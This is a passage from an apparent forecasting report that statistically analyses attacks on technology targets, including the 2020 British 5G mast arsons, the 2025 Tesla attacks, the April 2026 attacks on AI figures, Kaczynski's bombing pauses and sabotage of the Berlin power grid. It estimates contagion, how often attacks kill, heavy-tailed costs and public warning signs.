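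Porter and White applied this idea to terrorism in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (2012), using the daily number of attacks in Indonesia from 1994 to 2007. In their model, each attack raised the chance of another, and this effect faded over time. Indonesia had more days without attacks than a simple model would predict, but also days with several coordinated attacks. So they estimated the chance that a day would have any attack separately from the number of attacks on such a day. This approach would also suit the mast fires, because one arsonist may have set both Liverpool fires on 3 April, in which case they should count as one decision.

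A rough version of the model can be fitted to the British totals. Once independent attacks stop, the rate falls to 37 per cent of its level in τ/(1 − n) days, which is longer than τ because copies inspire further copies. The British rate took about 21 days to fall that far between April and May. If the decay time τ is seven days, the branching ratio n must be 0.67, and if τ is three days, n must be 0.86.

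The table compares these two versions with a third in which there is no copying and the outside cause of the fires fades at the same speed. All three start on 3 April and are scaled to reach 87 attacks by 26 May. In the two versions with copying, all the independent attacks happen on the first day.

| | Independent attacks | By 21 April | By 5 May | By 26 May | By 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
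| Reported | Unknown | 59 | 77 | 87 | 121 |
| Copying, decay time 7 days | 31 | 66 | 79 | 87 | 91 |
| Copying, decay time 3 days | 13 | 59 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| No copying | All | 54 | 74 | 87 | 93 |

The version with a three-day decay time fits almost perfectly up to 26 May, but this is weak evidence for it because there are only three data points and their definitions differ. The version without copying is never off by more than five attacks. The totals are therefore compatible both with 13 arsonists having prompted all the other fires and with every arsonist having acted independently. All three versions fail in June, when they predict between four and six more attacks but the reported total rose by 34. Either the definition changed or something new, such as another round of videos or local disputes, led to more independent attacks.

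### Copying or a shared cause

The rival explanation for any wave is that one outside event moves many people at about the same time. In Pakalapati and Davis's monthly counts of violent demonstrations in the United States, for example, May and June 2020 stand far above the other months, and they attribute this largely to the death of George Floyd on 25 May. A self-exciting model that did not include his death would count the first demonstrations as the cause of the later ones and produce a high branching ratio, even if people in each city were responding to the same news and not to one another.

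In Britain, the lockdown, the fear of the virus and the March videos could all have been shared causes of the fires. The fire in New Zealand on 27 March also suggests a shared cause, if the arsonist believed the theory about the virus, because there were no British fires to copy yet. But people celebrated videos of burning masts online, so potential arsonists could easily have seen earlier fires and copied them, although the videos don't prove that anyone did.

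One way to tell the explanations apart is to let the background rate μ rise and fall with some measure of the outside cause, and then test whether past attacks still help predict the next one. Publicity is a poor measure because it was partly a result of the fires. Tweets mentioning 5G and the virus peaked on 4 April, just after the first fires, and the number of news articles on the two subjects jumped that month because journalists were covering the attacks. If copycats learn of attacks through the news, a model that adjusts for news coverage will remove the copying effect it is meant to detect. A measure that arsonists cannot influence, such as the dates of lockdowns in different countries, would be better.

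A more direct test for copying would compare attacks that reached the national news with similar attacks that went unreported. People cannot copy an attack they have not heard of, so if more fires followed the reported attacks, that would be good evidence of copying. Researchers would need the exact dates and places of all the attacks, including the unreported ones. Ofcom has released dates, times and counties for attacks between November 2020 and January 2023, but that period begins after the main wave.

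Geography is a weaker test of copying. Copying should produce clusters around earlier attacks, and Mobile UK thought in April that the areas around Liverpool and Birmingham might become hotspots. But the same clusters could appear if a local Facebook group persuaded several people at once, or if one arsonist burned several masts.

If the version with a seven-day decay time were right, preventing one early fire would on average also prevent two later ones, and each new fire would be a reason to raise the forecast for the next two weeks. If the fires instead had a shared cause, arresting one arsonist would stop only that person's fires, and forecasters would learn more from following the lockdown than from the latest attack.

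Waves also affect a yearly forecast. If a country averages three attacks a year and they are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 95 per cent. If the attacks come in waves of three, the country averages one wave a year, and the chance falls to 63 per cent. The average number of attacks is the same, but more years have none and the bad years are worse. A forecaster should therefore count waves when estimating the chance of at least one attack. Insurers should count individual attacks because they have to pay for each one.

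### The Tesla attacks of 2025

In Europe, the attacks on Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, began differently, with a public call titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla" that circulated on anarchist blogs. Lubrano names Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden among the cities where attackers then hit dealerships. Saboteurs had already attacked Tesla in Frankfurt in 2023, and in 2024 the Vulkangruppe stopped production for several days at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin. The company estimated the damage there at several hundred million euros.

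Attacks can cluster in a third way, when several cells respond to the same published call. These cells are not copying one another, although the first fires may persuade the others that the campaign is real. In the formula, the call would temporarily raise the background rate μ, but mainly among anarchists, so a forecaster should not expect the same effect on a resident who is angry about a data centre.

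The call probably did not start the American attacks, because the count of more than 20 US incidents begins in January 2025, before the European spring campaign. Musk's work for the Trump administration is the obvious cause of both. That work also prompted large lawful protests, including those of the Tesla Takedown movement. Lubrano writes that the overlap made it harder to tell these protests from the clandestine attacks, but a forecaster can still count the two separately.

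More than 20 incidents in four months is about one every six days, far less frequent than the British mast fires at their height. The end of the wave is harder to date, because the American count stops in April and the European list gives cities but no dates. Musk left his government post at the end of May. If a complete list showed that attacks continued at the same rate until then and stopped soon afterwards, it would support a shared cause. If attacks had already faded while he was still in office, the wave would look more like a short burst of imitation, or one that ended because dealerships improved their security.

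### Was April 2026 a wave?

The broadest count of attacks in Europe and North America lists six in 2026 up to 5 December. Four of them happened between 6 and 10 April: the shots at the Indianapolis councillor's house, the fires in Pisa and near Bourges, and the firebomb at Sam Altman's home. If six attacks fell on random days between 1 January and 5 December, the chance of any four falling within five days of one another would be about one in 5,000.

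The week was probably less unusual than that figure suggests. The fires in Pisa and near Bourges came within hours of each other, and the anarchist cells that claimed them gave similar reasons, so they may have been a single operation. Counting them as one attack changes the odds to about one in 150. Most of the European cases also come from a list that Lubrano published on 11 May, so later sabotage may be missing. If the period ends on that date, the odds are about one in 25. Even those odds are weaker evidence of an unusual week than they seem, because the attacks prompted the test.

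The details make copying between the attacks unlikely. The European arsonists struck within about a day of the Indianapolis shooting and had presumably chosen their targets before it. The American attacks came four days apart, which leaves more time for copying, but the man accused of attacking Altman's home is a Texan who allegedly travelled to San Francisco to do it. According to Lubrano, he had previously called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. If the allegations are true, he was imitating a killing from 16 months earlier, and the Indianapolis shooting at most prompted him to act on an idea he already had. The alleged shots at Altman's house on 12 April are a more plausible case of copying, but their motive is unknown.

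Lubrano rejects the idea of a coordinated campaign and describes a "convergence towards similar targets", which amounts to a shared cause. This is plausible because AI was more prominent and more disliked in 2026 than in earlier years, and opponents could choose the same targets for different reasons. But a cause that builds up over a year explains a violent year much better than a violent week. Attacks had probably become more frequent, and these probably fell so close together by chance.

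Later events weakly support this. If each of the four attacks had triggered two-thirds of another on average, with a decay time of seven days, the chance of no triggered attack after 10 April would have been only about 15 per cent. The widest count includes no triggered attack after that date, but the shots of 12 April could be one, and a list that ends in May could omit others.

The April attacks should no longer raise the forecast for the 2027 question through imitation. With any decay time of a few weeks or less, their effect had vanished by December, leaving only the background rate. The forecast can stay at about 20 per cent. It should rise for a few weeks after any well-publicised attack on a data centre abroad or on an AI company's offices, because such an attack, though it wouldn't resolve the question itself, could inspire one that did.

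### Kaczynski's six-year pause

Kaczynski's 16 bombs fall into three groups. The dates below are those on which a bomb exploded or somebody found it.

| Period | Dates | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1982 | 25 May 1978; 9 May and 15 November 1979; 10 June 1980; 8 October 1981; 5 May and 2 July 1982 | 2 years and 10 months without a bomb |
| 1985–1987 | 15 May, 13 June, 15 November and 11 December 1985; 20 February 1987 | 6 years and 4 months without a bomb |
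| 1993–1995 | 22 and 24 June 1993; 10 December 1994; 24 April 1995 | Arrest in April 1996 |

The two long gaps take up more than half of the campaign. Sixteen bombs in 16.9 years is a rate of 0.95 a year. At that rate, the chance of no bomb in a given 6.3-year stretch is exp(−0.95 × 6.3), or 0.25 per cent. Using the 15 intervals between bombs instead gives a slightly lower rate and a chance of 0.36 per cent.

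The 0.3 per cent figure is the chance for a stretch chosen in advance, but the pause stands out because it was the longest of 15 intervals. If the dates of the first and last bombs are fixed and the other 14 fall at random between them, the chance of at least one interval this long is about 2 per cent. That is several times higher, but still low enough to make a constant rate doubtful.

Assuming a constant rate would also have falsely reassured a forecaster. From 1978 to February 1987 the bombs came at about 1.3 a year. If the bomber was still active at that rate, the chance of six years of silence was about one in 2,000. A forecaster who in early 1987 saw only a 10 per cent chance that the bomber had stopped for good would therefore have been more than 99 per cent sure of it by February 1993. Four months later, his bombs injured two people within two days.

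The mistake is to assume that a bomber is either active at his usual rate or has stopped for good, when he may also be waiting. Kaczynski had good reason to wait after a witness saw him at the scene in February 1987 and police circulated a sketch. A better model would let an attacker switch between active and quiet periods, each with its own rate. But two quiet periods are too few to estimate how long such pauses last. Adding only famous campaigns would bias the estimate, because a campaign that resumes after six years attracts attention, while one that never resumes may leave no evidence that the attacker had at first only paused.

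A self-exciting model would fit Kaczynski's dates better than a constant rate does, but the bombs of 22 and 24 June 1993 were close together because one man had prepared both, not because the first inspired the second. A branching ratio estimated from their timing could not be used to predict how many strangers would copy an attack they read about.

### The decline of Individualists Tending Towards the Wild

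Lubrano attributes 48 attacks to this Mexican network before its activity ebbed. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2026, that is 3.2 a year. At that rate, the chance of no attacks would be only 4 per cent in a single year and about one in 600 over two consecutive years. A gap in attacks therefore makes a constant rate implausible much sooner here than it did for Kaczynski, who attacked less than once a year.

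But the 48 are the network's own claims. Real violence may have fallen less than the claims did, either because members exaggerated in the early years or because they later kept attacking without issuing communiqués. A forecaster would need police or press records of the attacks to choose between these explanations.

Even if the decline is real, it may not be permanent. A network can outlast the arrest or retirement of any one member, and people who never met the founders can revive its name. The old average of 3.2 a year is too high for a 2027 forecast, but zero would repeat the mistake of the forecaster in early 1993. A low rate based on the most recent years, with a prior that allows for a return, is more defensible. One verified new attack should raise that rate sharply.

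## Estimating how severe an attack would be

Forecasters have to estimate how much harm an attack would do as well as how likely it is. Harm can mean deaths, injuries, the cost of repairs and lost production, or the number of people who lose power, phone service or transport. Each needs its own estimate because these measures rank attacks differently. Kaczynski's bombings, which killed three people and injured 23, were more severe in deaths and injuries than the 2020 arson attacks on British phone masts, which killed nobody. The arson attacks were more severe in the disruption they caused to phone service.

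The estimates below count deaths among victims but not attackers, so the Nevada substation case of February 2026, in which only the apparent attacker died, does not count as a fatal attack.

### How often attacks kill

Most attacks on technology targets damage property. The two largest sets of cases, the at least 189 attacks by the Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts and the 105 mast arsons in the Global Terrorism Database, include no deaths. If one in 100 such attacks were fatal, there would be a 5 per cent chance of no deaths in 294 attacks. The true share of fatal attacks is therefore probably below 1 per cent, at least for arsonists who are not trying to kill.

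Attacks on the nuclear industry have been deadlier. De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues (2023), in *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, found 91 attacks in the same database between 1970 and 2020, which killed 19 people and injured 117. At most 19 of the attacks (21 per cent) were fatal, and fewer if any attack killed more than one person. Separatists and jihadists caused most of the deaths, while anti-nuclear extremists mainly targeted installations and building sites. Twelve attacks targeted scientists or engineers. The overall share would overstate the risk of death when someone sets fire to an empty building, and may understate it when the target is an engineer.

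*Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* reports that 20 of 99 subway bombings with known outcomes (20 per cent) killed someone. The share was almost the same for Kaczynski's bombs, at three of 16 (19 per cent). Severity seems to depend much more on whether attackers aim at people than on whether the target has anything to do with technology.

### The largest acts of sabotage

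| Attack | Stated target | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Grünheide, March 2024 | Tesla | About 12,000 workers and 10,000 residents |
| French railways, July 2024 | The Paris Olympics | About 800,000 passengers |
| Cannes, May 2025 | The film festival and nearby technology factories | About 160,000 homes |
| Berlin, September 2025 | The Adlershof technology park | About 50,000 people |
| Berlin, January 2026 | The fossil fuel industry and AI data centres | About 100,000 people and 2,200 businesses |

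Estimates of the cost of the Grünheide attack differ widely. The plant's manager put it "in the high nine-digit euro range", according to Michigan Public's *Tesla evacuates its Germany plant. Musk blames 'eco-terrorists' for suspected arson* (2024). Taken literally, that means at least €500 million. The newspaper Bild estimated €60 million, according to newmobility.news' *Tesla's Grünheide factory sabotaged by activist group* (2024). DW's *Germany* (2024) reports that the factory had no power from 5 March until the evening of 11 March, which reduced production by 1,000 cars a day.

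That makes roughly 7,000 cars. A loss of €500 million would be more than €70,000 per car, more than the price of a new Model Y. Full production took longer to resume, and the company's figure may include damaged equipment. But Tesla also saved the cost of materials and could build some of the cars later. Bild's figure comes to about €9,000 per car, which is more plausible.

The cost of the January 2026 blackout in Berlin is even less certain, because nobody seems to have added it up. A month later, the city government still had no total, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026). It listed about €200,000 of damage to building equipment at the Free University and more than €100,000 at a research centre, but gave no figure for thawed laboratory samples or delayed doctorates. By August, the city had reimbursed nearly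 €900,000 in hotel bills, according to RTL's *Mega-Blackout in Berlin kostet 900.000 Euro!* (2026).

These items add up to about €1.2 million. Lubrano estimates the damage from the Adlershof attack in the tens of millions, although the January blackout hit about twice as many people and lasted longer. The January sum is small because it leaves out the grid repairs and nearly all the losses of households and businesses. A forecaster who compared the two published figures would wrongly rank the Adlershof attack as the more severe.

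Counting the people affected avoids the problem of prices but ignores how long they went without power. By number of homes, the Cannes outage was more than three times as severe as the January blackout in Berlin. But the Berlin blackout lasted about 100 hours, the longest in the city's post-war history, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026). DW (2026) reports that 24,700 households were still without power on the Tuesday, about three days after the fire. By then, the outage had amounted to almost 1.8 million household-hours for those households alone (24,700 × 72). To match that, the Cannes outage would have had to last 11 hours for every home affected.

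### Harm beyond the target

A power line or railway serves everyone connected to it, so people who sabotage it to hurt one company also hurt all the other users. The other users may even suffer more, because a large firm can afford standby generators, which few households have.

According to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin (2026), the January 2026 outage in Berlin hit six hospitals, 74 care facilities with room for 2,489 residents, and four refugee shelters housing 1,137 people. The authorities did not have to evacuate any hospital or care home, but RTÉ (2026) reports that many people spent more than four days without heating in freezing weather. Cold can kill frail people days after an attack and miles from it, and an incident database would probably not record such deaths. The share of sabotage attacks that kill may therefore be somewhat higher than the share recorded in the databases.

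Severity also depends on how quickly engineers can restore power. In Berlin, the grid operator brought in contractors and colleagues from Hamburg so that crews could work on two connections at once, around the clock. The same arson would have counted as a more severe attack in a city with fewer spare engineers.

*Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a previously unknown group calling itself Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath") claimed responsibility for an arson that apparently blacked out part of the Marzahn district. The group's letter criticised capitalism, so this may not have been an attack on technology, but a forecast of how many Berliners will lose power to sabotage should still include it.

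### Heavy tails

The cost of attacks on technology seems to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. De Cauwer and colleagues could find the property loss for only 34 of their 91 nuclear incidents. Ten caused none, 21 caused less than $1 million each, and the other three caused $1.2 million, $2.5 million and $5.6 million, for a total of less than $31 million. Even the lowest estimate for Grünheide is about twice that, although it includes lost production. An insurer who set premiums from the average of the earlier losses would have charged far too little.

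The best-known attempt to measure the tail of terrorism concerns deaths. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event or something the historical record should have led people to expect. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Their method had four steps:

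1. Remove the attack on New York from the data, then draw a new sample of the same size at random, allowing repeats.
2. Fit a curve to the deadliest attacks in the sample, usually those that killed at least ten people.
3. Use the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more, the reported toll in New York.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

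One of the curves was a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people falls in proportion to x^−1.4. Attacks ten times as deadly are then about 25 times as rare. That is a slow decline, so very large attacks remain possible. On this curve the chance that any one deadly attack would be as large as New York was 0.000027. Over the whole period:

expected number = 13,274 × 0.000027 = 0.36

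chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−0.36) = 30%

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data do not clearly favour any of these curves. Clauset and Woodard give 11 to 35 per cent as their main result, but that range reflects only the choice of curve. Including the uncertainty within each fit widens the range to between 6 and 67 per cent. Even 6 per cent supports their conclusion that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

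Their forecast for 2012–2021 depended mostly on the assumed number of deadly attacks. With 400 a year, the chance of another attack on that scale was 4 to 12 per cent. With 2,000 a year it was 19 to 46 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. No attack on that scale happened in those ten years, which is evidence against only the highest figures.

The calculation treats every attack as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Other statisticians questioned this assumption when the journal published the work (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). Clauset and Woodard themselves write that it would be "foolish" to believe the assumption in a very strong sense, but argue that it holds well enough for the whole world over several decades.

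The worldwide power law would not hold for attacks on technology targets. The database contains only attacks that killed someone, so its curves describe the number of deaths in fatal attacks, and most attacks on technology kill no one. The power law also starts at about ten deaths, while no single attack in the chronology since 1970 killed more than one victim, so the chronology has no data to fit it to. Using the worldwide curve would mean assuming that deaths from burning a pylon at night follow the same distribution as deaths from attacks like the 2007 bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

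The method would be more useful for costs or household-hours, and Clauset and Woodard say it could handle other measures of severity. But the method works best with about 100 events or more, and nobody has consistent figures for that many acts of sabotage. Until someone does, planning for an attack several times worse than Grünheide or Berlin is safer than giving a precise probability for one.

### The chance of a fatal attack in a year

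A forecaster can estimate the chance of a fatal attack by multiplying the yearly rate of attacks by the share that are fatal. The widest count for Europe and North America includes 21 attacks since the start of 2021, none with a reported death. Nineteen were on property or infrastructure, and two, both in 2026, were on people. Attacks on people and attacks on property or infrastructure need separate calculations because the share that are fatal differs so much between them.

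Attacks on property averaged 3.2 a year over the whole period and ran at a yearly rate of 4.3 in 2026. Taking the midpoint of 3.75 and a fatal share of 0.2 per cent, which is what the Jeffreys prior gives for no deaths in 294 attacks:

3.75 × 0.002 = 0.0075 fatal attacks a year

That is one in about 130 years. Attacks on people averaged 0.34 a year but ran at 2.15 in 2026, with a midpoint of 1.25. Kaczynski's record supplies a fatal share of 19 per cent:

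1.25 × 0.19 = 0.24 fatal attacks a year

Together the two rates give a 22 per cent chance of at least one fatal attack in a year, and attacks on people account for nearly all of it. The fatal share is based on only sixteen bombs, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from 4 to 46 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with both inputs.

| Attacks on people a year | 4% kill | 19% kill | 46% kill |
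|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (average since 2021) | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 1.25 (midpoint) | 6% | 22% | 44% |
| 2.15 (rate in 2026) | 9% | 34% | 63% |

The table's extremes, 2 and 63 per cent, each depend on two unlikely assumptions both being true, so 6 to 44 per cent is a more useful range. The figure for the 2027 question is far lower because that question excludes attacks on people. If the chance of a qualifying attack is 20 per cent and 1 per cent of such attacks kill someone, the chance of a fatal one is about one in 500. That may be too low, since the 1 per cent comes mostly from arson and the question also covers shootings.

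### Attacks that failed by luck

Nobody died in the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's house, but that may have been luck. A forecaster can allow for luck by estimating how often the same attack would kill someone if it happened 100 times. A guess might be 15 times for the shooting and five for the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, which also killed nobody. On those guesses, the expected number of fatal attacks is 0.2 out of two, or 10 per cent.

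Such near misses should raise a forecast that takes its fatal share from the two attacks of 2026, which killed nobody, but not one that uses Kaczynski's 19 per cent. His share already counts the 13 bombs that killed nobody, some of them by luck. Using a share of 10 per cent instead would lower the middle forecast from 22 to 12 per cent.

Forecasters should also adjust for bad luck, because adjusting only for lucky escapes always raises the estimate. The 1970 University of Wisconsin bombing killed someone, but the bombers chose the middle of the night and believed the building was empty, so it should count as less than one full fatal attack.

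Clauset and Woodard point out that their data contain only attacks that happened, so their estimates already reflect past prevention efforts. The same is true of the rates used here. A forecaster who expects policing to stay about as effective should therefore leave out plots that police stopped, such as the 2021 plot against an Amazon data centre. If police lost the staff or legal powers to run undercover operations, some of those plots would become attacks, and the forecaster should raise the yearly rate.

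## Public warning signs before escalation

A base rate of about 20 per cent for the 2027 question averages over dangerous years and quiet ones. Public signs such as polls, protests, threats, angry posts and calls to burn things might help a forecaster tell which kind of year is coming. After almost any attack, commentators can find some of these signs in the months before it. A sign is useful as a warning only if it appears before attacks, is weaker or absent when no attack follows, and leaves time for somebody to act.

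The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before an attack than when no attack follows. Suppose that threats rose before six of ten attacks, and also rose in three of ten similar periods that passed quietly:

likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.3 = 2

A 20 per cent chance equals odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a 33 per cent chance. If threats had risen in six of the ten quiet periods as well, the ratio would be 1, and the forecast should stay at 20 per cent however alarming the threats were.

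Nobody seems to have calculated such a ratio for any public warning sign of attacks on technology. Attacks are few, and people rarely study the months in which nothing happened. The evidence consists of attitude surveys, threat counts and a handful of cases with reliable dates.

### Fear of the technology

Fear of AI is common. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) cites polls in which 61 per cent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and 57 per cent, equivalent to about 150 million adults, rated its risks to society as high. In 2026, two attacks on AI executives or officials who back data centres had a stated motive. Fear this widespread is present every month, whether or not an attack occurs, so its likelihood ratio as a monthly warning sign must be close to 1.

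GNET quotes a 2026 paper in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that reports a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. But forecasters need to know when somebody will commit violence, and this finding only covers who approves of it.

The British mast fires of 2020 prompted Jolley and Paterson's *Pylons ablaze* (2020), which surveyed 601 British residents online on 10 April, eight days after the fires in Birmingham and Belfast. Participants rated five statements about a hidden link between 5G and Covid-19 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and reported how angry they felt at that moment. They then read part of a news report on the mast fires and rated how justified the fires were and how likely they would be to do the same.

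Support for the theory and for the arson was low. Belief in the theory averaged 1.9, and willingness to commit similar arson averaged 1.2, barely above the lowest possible score. People who believed the theory more strongly found the fires more justified, with a correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and were somewhat more willing to copy them, with a correlation of 0.31. After adjustment for age, gender, education, experience of Covid-19 and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, each extra point of belief was associated with 0.44 points more justification and 0.19 points more willingness.

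Anger seems to explain very little of the link between belief and violence in Jolley and Paterson's figures, although they emphasise its role, particularly among the most paranoid participants. The path through anger accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.44 points and 0.01 of the 0.19, and the rest of the association runs directly from the belief to the approval of arson. A forecaster would have learned more by tracking how many people blamed the masts for the virus than by tracking how angry the British public was.

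Belief in the 5G theory was also almost uncorrelated with approval of violence in general (r = 0.03) and with general willingness to use it (r = −0.04). Those who sympathised with the arsonists were not especially violent, and an ordinary survey about political violence would probably have missed them.

The study cannot show that the belief came first, because there had been more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism that month by 10 April, and some participants may have taken up the theory because of the fires. The study also measured what people said about arson, and there is no sign that any of them committed it. Facebook provides better evidence of timing. Posts there about 5G and the virus multiplied in February, weeks before the first British fires, which would have left enough time to act. But Britons had feared 3G masts and wifi since the early 2000s with only occasional vandalism,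 so a forecaster who raised the alarm at every such fear would have been wrong for well over a decade. The 2020 theory added a new accusation, that the masts were killing people that very month. Such an accusation is probably a better warning sign than fear, though the evidence comes from a single wave of attacks.

### Approval of violence

Surveys on political violence produce very different figures. The University of California, Davis, has run one every year since 2022. It covers acts from property damage to killing, and targets such as community members, civil servants and leaders, according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* gives results for the 8,620 people who took part in 2022. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent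 threat* (2025) reports far lower support for political violence, while an Emerson College poll that the Soufan Center cites found high support among young people.

| Survey | Question | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| UC Davis, Republicans | Is violence usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political objectives? | 35–50%, depending on the group |
| UC Davis, Democrats | The same | 25–27%, depending on the group |
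| UC Davis, everyone | Are you very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes? | Under 3% |
| Polarization Research Lab | Do you support acts such as partisan murder? | Under 1% |
| Emerson College, ages 18 to 29 | Was the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive at least somewhat acceptable? | 41% |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. In research described by the Ohio State Democracy Institute, an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers, and many had taken "use of force" to mean legal action, the removal of a president or non-violent military involvement. Pear also warns that the gap between the parties depends on which 17 objectives the survey listed. Republicans were no more willing than Democrats to commit violence themselves.

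Even the low survey estimates imply far more people willing to commit political violence than there are attacks. If one American adult in a thousand were truly willing to kill for politics, that would be more than 250,000 people, whereas Zoschak and Keneally list 74 incidents for 2025. The level of approval therefore can't be used to estimate the number of attacks. A change in answers to the same questions over time might still be a warning sign, and the UC Davis series allows a rough test of this.

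UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that support for political violence and willingness to engage in it stayed largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025, with small increases in the share who thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances. More than 20 attacks on Tesla in the United States occurred during that year, so forecasters who waited for public opinion to shift would have missed them.

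Support for political violence then fell. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 it had dropped on 51 of 53 indicators in UC Davis research. Garen Wintemute leads that research, which has followed a fixed group of more than 7,500 people for four years. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that support fell across the ideological spectrum, although supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement remained the most likely to justify violence. Yet the yearly rate of attacks on technology in Europe and North America had roughly doubled in the widest count, and in the United States there had been the shots in Indianapolis and the firebomb at Sam Altman's home.

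Approval of violence therefore looks like a poor warning sign, but the test has weaknesses. The survey is annual, so it cannot show whether support fell before April 2026 or afterwards, perhaps because the attacks repelled people. General questions about political violence may also miss growing tolerance for attacks on one target, as they would probably have missed sympathy for the mast arsonists. Kleinfeld considers whether people have switched their anger from politicians to data centres and finds "a little evidence of that", though not enough to explain much of the fall.

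Individuals also often change their minds about political violence. Between 2022 and 2023, support for it fell among 19.9 per cent of respondents and rose among 14.2 per cent, according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Life events and change in support for political violence*. About a third of respondents changed their views, though the net change was under six points. Some of these changes must reflect careless answers to a question people rarely think about.

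### Organised opposition

Lawful opposition to data centres has grown much faster than violence. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 833 opposition groups and 75 blocked or delayed projects in early 2026. Fortune (2026) describes one case, a 250-megawatt site whose developer gave up. Opponents complained about water, air quality and costs, and they petitioned, protested and attended public meetings.

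Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* notes that Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses. That is no reason to distrust the count, but the project will find more opposition groups as its searches improve and as more data centres are proposed, even if each proposal is no more unpopular than before.

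The growth of these groups has not been a reliable warning sign so far. Their number doubled, while the count of attacks on American data centres with a known anti-technology motive stayed at zero. A group's presence is also weak evidence that an attack will happen in a particular place. Suppose someone attacks one local official over a data centre every year, always in a place with an organised group. If the 833 groups are all in different places, the yearly chance of such an attack in each place is about one in 800.

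Opposition could even indicate lower risk if people who might otherwise act alone join a campaign and see it win. Protesters who approve of violence do not necessarily commit it. A researcher writing for Brookings found that support for political violence among participants in protests against Trump grew during his second term, at least until the October 2025 round, while the protests remained overwhelmingly peaceful.

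Police intelligence units have begun to write reports on critics of data centres. The Intercept (2026) obtained one from Philadelphia and others from local fusion centres. A police spokesman told the outlet that such assessments offer "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity as criminal. According to Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics*, the US Capitol Police circulated a note in April 2026 warning that opposition to data centres could endanger members of Congress, although the force was not investigating any threats to Congress with that motive. Opposition to data centres is such a weak sign of violence that nearly all the people police watch because of it will be harmless, and some may conclude that the authorities regard ordinary objection as a crime.

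### Grievance and closed channels

The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage has proposed a theory of how opposition to AI might turn violent, starting from three kinds of grievance. People may lose work or pay higher electricity bills while a few companies profit. They may see governments fail to regulate AI, or use it for surveillance and killing. They may also suffer more personal harm, for example if an AI system injures someone close to them or they lose a community.

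In this theory, AI is different because there is often nobody to blame for its decisions. When software rejects a benefits claim, no official decided the case, and the programmers made their choices months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage calls this an accountability gap and expects people to respond by blaming whoever and whatever they can see, including executives, councillors who approve data centres, and the buildings and substations themselves.

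Courts, regulators and retraining schemes take years to adapt, and AI changes faster than that. In the last step, people may come to believe that they have no lawful way to get redress, and a few may then turn to violence. Veilleux-Lepage regards this belief as the precondition for escalation that appears most consistently in the literature on political violence.

He says the theory is not meant to predict how often violence will occur or when. He also concedes that hundreds of millions of people have these grievances and fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but grievance is so common that its presence gives a forecaster little help. The theory is better at explaining the choice of target, such as why someone with a complaint about a vast industry might shoot at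 one councillor's house.

The part about closed channels is the most useful for forecasting, because channels open and close at particular times and places. Two surveys give it some support, though both again measured attitudes. In the UC Davis study of life events, people who said "I gave up on politics" were more likely to have become more supportive of violence. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries in which people who felt that society shut out their group were more supportive of political violence, though their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken that link.

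In November 2026, American voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Together with the 75 projects that opponents delayed or stopped in a single quarter, these results make it hard to argue that people who object to a data centre near their home have no lawful way to prevent it. If a lack of lawful options raises the risk of violence, that risk should have fallen in those places, and it should rise again wherever a court or state legislature overturns the vote.

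The ballots give other possible attackers much less of a say. A county that bans data centres does not stop anyone from building more powerful AI elsewhere, so a person who expects AI to cause human extinction may feel as shut out as before. The anarchist cells that burn building sites in Europe reject elections altogether. A forecaster could reasonably use the results to lower slightly the estimated chance of an attack by an angry resident, without changing the rest of the forecast.

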